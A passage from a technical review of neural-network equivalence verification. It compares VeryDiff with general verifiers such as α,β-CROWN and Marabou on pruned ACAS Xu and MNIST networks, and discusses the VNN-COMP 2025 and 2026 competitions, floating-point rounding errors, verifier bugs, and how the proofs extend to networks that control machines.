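Splitting on the sign of n removes the error. The sign is the same in both copies, so a verifier that applies the condition to both finds a difference of 0 in each case. But the general verifier needs two cases to prove what a difference bound shows in one pass, and each further unstable pair can double the number of cases.

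### VeryDiff against the general tools

Teuber and colleagues tested whether general verifiers are good enough. They used the pruned ACAS Xu and MNIST networks on which they had measured the benefit of the difference zonotope, and compared VeryDiff with four other tools:

- α,β-CROWN, the fastest verifier in the 2024 edition of VNN-COMP, the field's annual competition.
- Marabou, the fastest verifier there that runs only on ordinary processors.
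- NNEquiv, an equivalence verifier that follows sets of values through both networks and splits on the signs of neurons. It does not use weight differences.
- MILPEquiv, which translates both networks into a mixed-integer linear program.

| Tool | ACAS Xu proofs | ACAS Xu counterexamples | MNIST proofs | MNIST counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeryDiff | 150 | 153 | 352 | 62 |
| α,β-CROWN | 121 | 150 | 175 | 110 |
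| Marabou | 110 | 109 | 10 | 24 |
| NNEquiv | 37 | 142 | 0 | 103 |
| MILPEquiv | 16 | 3 | – | – |

There were 306 ACAS Xu problems and 701 MNIST problems. MILPEquiv timed out so often on MNIST that Teuber and colleagues ran it only on the first 400 problems, where it found 7 proofs and 28 counterexamples.

VeryDiff proved 24% more ACAS Xu problems than α,β-CROWN. Difference tracking explains almost none of that lead, since VeryDiff proved 149 problems without it. The lead more likely comes from VeryDiff's fast passes and input splitting.

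The MNIST results are much better evidence for difference tracking. VeryDiff proved 352 problems with difference tracking and only 23 without it, while α,β-CROWN proved 175. The other tools nearly always timed out on the larger regions, where difference bounds were often still tight enough for a proof.

The test conditions favoured VeryDiff. Every tool ran on a single thread of a desktop processor, with two minutes per problem. α,β-CROWN is designed to process many subproblems at once on a graphics processor (GPU), and Teuber and colleagues had to adapt its recommended settings to the single thread. It might have proved many more problems on a GPU.

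Its MNIST settings also reserve 80% of the time for tightening the bounds on individual neurons. Teuber and colleagues warn that this may exaggerate VeryDiff's 517-fold median speedup on the problems that both tools solved. They consider the numbers of solved problems accurate, but the settings leave at most 24 seconds of the two-minute limit for everything else, so a longer limit could have changed those numbers too. On ACAS Xu, where this caveat doesn't apply, the median speedup was 15-fold.

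Teuber and colleagues say their experiments "conclusively" show the advantage of specialised tools for networks with similar weights. The evidence is strong for a single processor thread and a short time limit. They did not run Habeeb and Prabhakar's implementation, because that approach relies on combined networks and α,β-CROWN, which they had already tested.

### Finding counterexamples

α,β-CROWN found 110 counterexamples on MNIST and VeryDiff found 62. Even NNEquiv, which proved nothing there, found 103. Teuber and colleagues suspect that α,β-CROWN's advantage comes from its adversarial attacks, which search for a violation before the slower work of proving begins.

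Such an attack typically starts at some point, calculates which small change would increase the output difference fastest, makes that change, and repeats. Its advantage over trying random points is greatest when there are many inputs. Suppose the difference is a sum of 784 equally weighted inputs, each between −1 and 1. The difference is largest at the corner of the region where every input is 1, and an attack that follows the slope reaches that corner. At a random point the inputs mostly cancel, and the difference is typically about 2% of the maximum. With five inputs, it is typically about 26%, which may be why VeryDiff did as well as α,β-CROWN on ACAS Xu.

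VeryDiff could use the same attacks, but Teuber and colleagues leave this to future work. Until then, running both tools makes sense. No problem can have both a valid proof and a valid counterexample, so VeryDiff's 352 proofs and α,β-CROWN's 110 counterexamples together settle 462 of the 701 MNIST problems, compared with 414 for VeryDiff alone.

Many violations can be found without a search. Three MNIST networks, 100 images and eight regions per image make 2,400 possible problems. Teuber and colleagues dropped every problem with a violation at the centre of its region, which left 701, all on the smallest network. These numbers imply that removing 5% of the neurons changed some score by at least 1 at the centre of 1,699 regions, including every region for the two larger networks. (One of the paper's tables lists 1,761 counterexamples for VeryDiff on this benchmark, which is 1,699 plus 62.)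 It is therefore worth running both networks on a few inputs before attempting a proof.

### The 2025 and 2026 competitions

α,β-CROWN has improved since that test. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, again list it in first place. That year's version can discard parts of a subproblem that it has already ruled out and tighten the bounds on the rest. Its developers report that this cut the total running time by more than half when they verified the stability of neural network controllers. An equal gain on equivalence problems would help, but would not make up for a median speedup of 15.

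The 2026 competition made it easier to compare two networks directly. VNN-LIB, the standard file format for verification problems, previously could not state a property of several networks, so an equivalence problem had to be written as a combined network. Version 2.0 allows several networks in one property (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). One new benchmark, isomorphic_acasxu_2026, has 50 problems with an average time limit of about 100 seconds. Its name suggests that it concerns ACAS Xu networks with matching structure.

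α,β-CROWN finished first in 2026 as well. None of the 13 tools was ReluDiff, NeuroDiff or VeryDiff, so the competition doesn't show how they would compare with it on a GPU.

General and specialised tools are also becoming harder to distinguish. PyRAT, a general verifier that finished third, handles the new properties with zonotopes that relate several inputs or networks to one another. Teuber and colleagues suggest adding difference bounds to general verifiers such as Marabou. For one network with two inputs, Fukuda and colleagues found that splitting on differences usually solved more problems than splitting on single neurons, which is another reason to combine the approaches.

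Specialised tools may also be getting easier to write. Vibecheck, a general verifier that finished second in 2026, took its developers two months to produce with the AI coding tool Claude Code.

### Real numbers and rounded numbers

Both kinds of tool usually prove statements about networks that compute with real numbers, but computers keep a limited number of digits and round the result of nearly every operation.

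Rounding also affects a verifier's own calculations, and could make a bound slightly too narrow. ReluDiff and NeuroDiff avoid this by rounding outward (every lower limit down and every upper limit up), so the resulting interval is sound for the real-number networks. Teuber and colleagues point out that this is not enough, because it ignores the rounding when the networks themselves run.

A small example shows the problem. Let f and f' both compute

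max(0, x + 2048) − 2048, with x in [0, 1].

Suppose f runs in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic and f' in 16-bit. The weights and biases are 1, 2,048 and −2,048, which 16-bit numbers represent exactly, so W' = W and b' = b. The difference bound is [0, 0], which proves ε-equivalence for every positive ε. But 16-bit numbers between 2,048 and 4,096 are 2 apart, so at x = 1, f' rounds 2,049 to 2,048 and returns 0, while f returns 1.

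Even the order of additions can change the result. In 16-bit floating-point arithmetic, (2048 + 1) + 1 gives 2,048 because rounding removes each 1, but 2048 + (1 + 1) gives 2,050. Two machines that add in different orders could therefore get different answers from the same network on the same input.

These numbers are chosen to make the error large. Normally, one 16-bit operation changes its result by at most about 0.05%. Rounding the weights to 16 bits has a similar effect, changing most of them by less than 0.1%. So if the compressed network also computes in 16 bits, a proof that covers only the weight changes may miss errors of similar size across thousands of operations.

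According to Teuber and colleagues, no available equivalence verifier comes with a principled argument that its proofs remain valid under floating-point rounding. They therefore left the 16-bit benchmarks of Paulsen and colleagues out of their evaluation. If the networks in those benchmarks store 16-bit weights but compute in 32 bits, the rounding error per operation is about 8,000 times smaller than in 16-bit arithmetic. In that case, most of the earlier proofs probably hold in practice, especially those with ε = 1, but nobody has proved this.

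One remedy is to add a rounding term at every layer, as QEBVerif does for integer networks. This is harder for floating-point numbers because the error depends on the size of the values and the order of the operations, and because f has rounding error too. Another is to bound the total rounding error of each network separately. If rounding moves the output of f by at most ρ and that of f' by at most ρ', a real-number proof for the tolerance ε − ρ − ρ' is enough. This works well when both errors are much smaller than ε.

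The competition faces the same problem when it checks counterexamples. Earlier editions let a counterexample miss the stated limits by a small tolerance, so in principle one tool could prove a property, another could "refute" it, and both answers could count as correct. Under the 2026 rules, the input must satisfy its limits exactly, and the organisers run the network on it with a fixed version of standard software. If the output misses its limits by no more than 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but the result no longer counts against a tool that reported a proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the verdict on cases extremely close to a limit still depends on how the arithmetic is done.

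Some general verifiers go further. PyRAT's developers describe it as sound for floating-point arithmetic when it runs on an ordinary processor.

### What the programs actually check

A theorem about an algorithm may not apply to a program that departs from it. NeuroDiff's code checks only one output, so even when it reports a proof, the other scores may have changed by any amount and the predicted class may be different. Suppose f scores class A at 1.0 and class B at 0.9, while f' scores them at 1.0 and 1.5. The score for A is the same, but the prediction changes from A to B.

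Teuber and colleagues removed benchmark problems that were already violated at the centre of the input region. This left 1,089 MNIST problems when they checked only one output, but 701 when they checked all of them. So in 388 problems, more than a third, another score had already changed too much at the centre, and NeuroDiff could still have reported some of these as proved. For ACAS Xu the numbers were 338 and 306, so checking only one output misses a violation in at least 32 problems.

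The VeriPrune paper presents a method for verifying pruned networks, but Teuber and colleagues found that the available code was bit-for-bit identical to ReluDiff's. They therefore left VeriPrune out of their comparison.

Verifiers can also have bugs. On 13 problems, Marabou returned a false counterexample, while all the other tools proved equivalence. Teuber and colleagues reported these cases to its developers as a possible bug.

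A false proof is harder to detect than a false counterexample, which can be checked by running both networks on it. ACT, another tool in the 2026 competition, checks for false proofs by comparing its computed bounds with the values that occur when the network runs on sample inputs. Developers of a differential verifier could do the same by running f and f' on many inputs and checking that the difference between each pair of corresponding neurons stays within its computed bound. A difference outside its bound would reveal a bug, but passing the test would not prove that there are none.

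### Inputs and errors outside the proof

Even a correct proof applies only to inputs in the specified region. An MNIST region that allows each pixel to change by up to 3 grey levels contains only slight variations of one test image. A new picture of the same digit will almost always differ by more than that in some pixel, so the proof does not cover it. Teuber and colleagues cite this limitation as a reason for confidence-based equivalence, which they can prove on larger regions.

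The definition of ε-equivalence also assumes that both networks receive the same input, which stops being true when a network controls a machine. Habeeb and colleagues consider two copies of a machine, one controlled by f and the other by f'. Both start in the same state, but once the controllers' outputs differ slightly, the machines move to slightly different states. From then on, the controllers receive different inputs.

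Their solution is a stronger property: if the inputs differ by at most δ, the outputs may differ by at most Lδ + ε. An ε-equivalence proof can supply part of this. For two inputs x and x' in the region,

|f'(x') − f(x)| ≤ |f'(x') − f(x')| + |f(x') − f(x)|.

ε-equivalence bounds the first term on the right by ε. If f changes by at most L per unit of change in its input, the other term is at most Lδ.

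Now suppose that the machine's next state is A times its current state plus B times the controller's output, where A and B are numbers. If the states differ by s at one step, they differ at the next by at most

(|A| + |B|L)s + |B|ε.

With A = 1, B = 0.1, L = 2 and ε = 0.05, the bound on the difference is 0.005 after one step, 0.13 after 10 and 0.93 after 20. The actual difference may be much smaller, but ε-equivalence alone cannot rule out this growth. The argument also applies only while both machines stay inside the region the proof covers.

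Habeeb, in *Reasoning about Safety of Camera-Based Neural Network Controlled Systems*, describes the aim as transferring safety proofs from one version of a controller to the next. The old proof must leave a margin of at least ε. For example, if an output above 1 is dangerous and ε is 0.05, the proof must show that f never exceeds 0.95 in the region. Errors in f also carry over. If f reaches 1.2 somewhere, f' exceeds 1.15 there.
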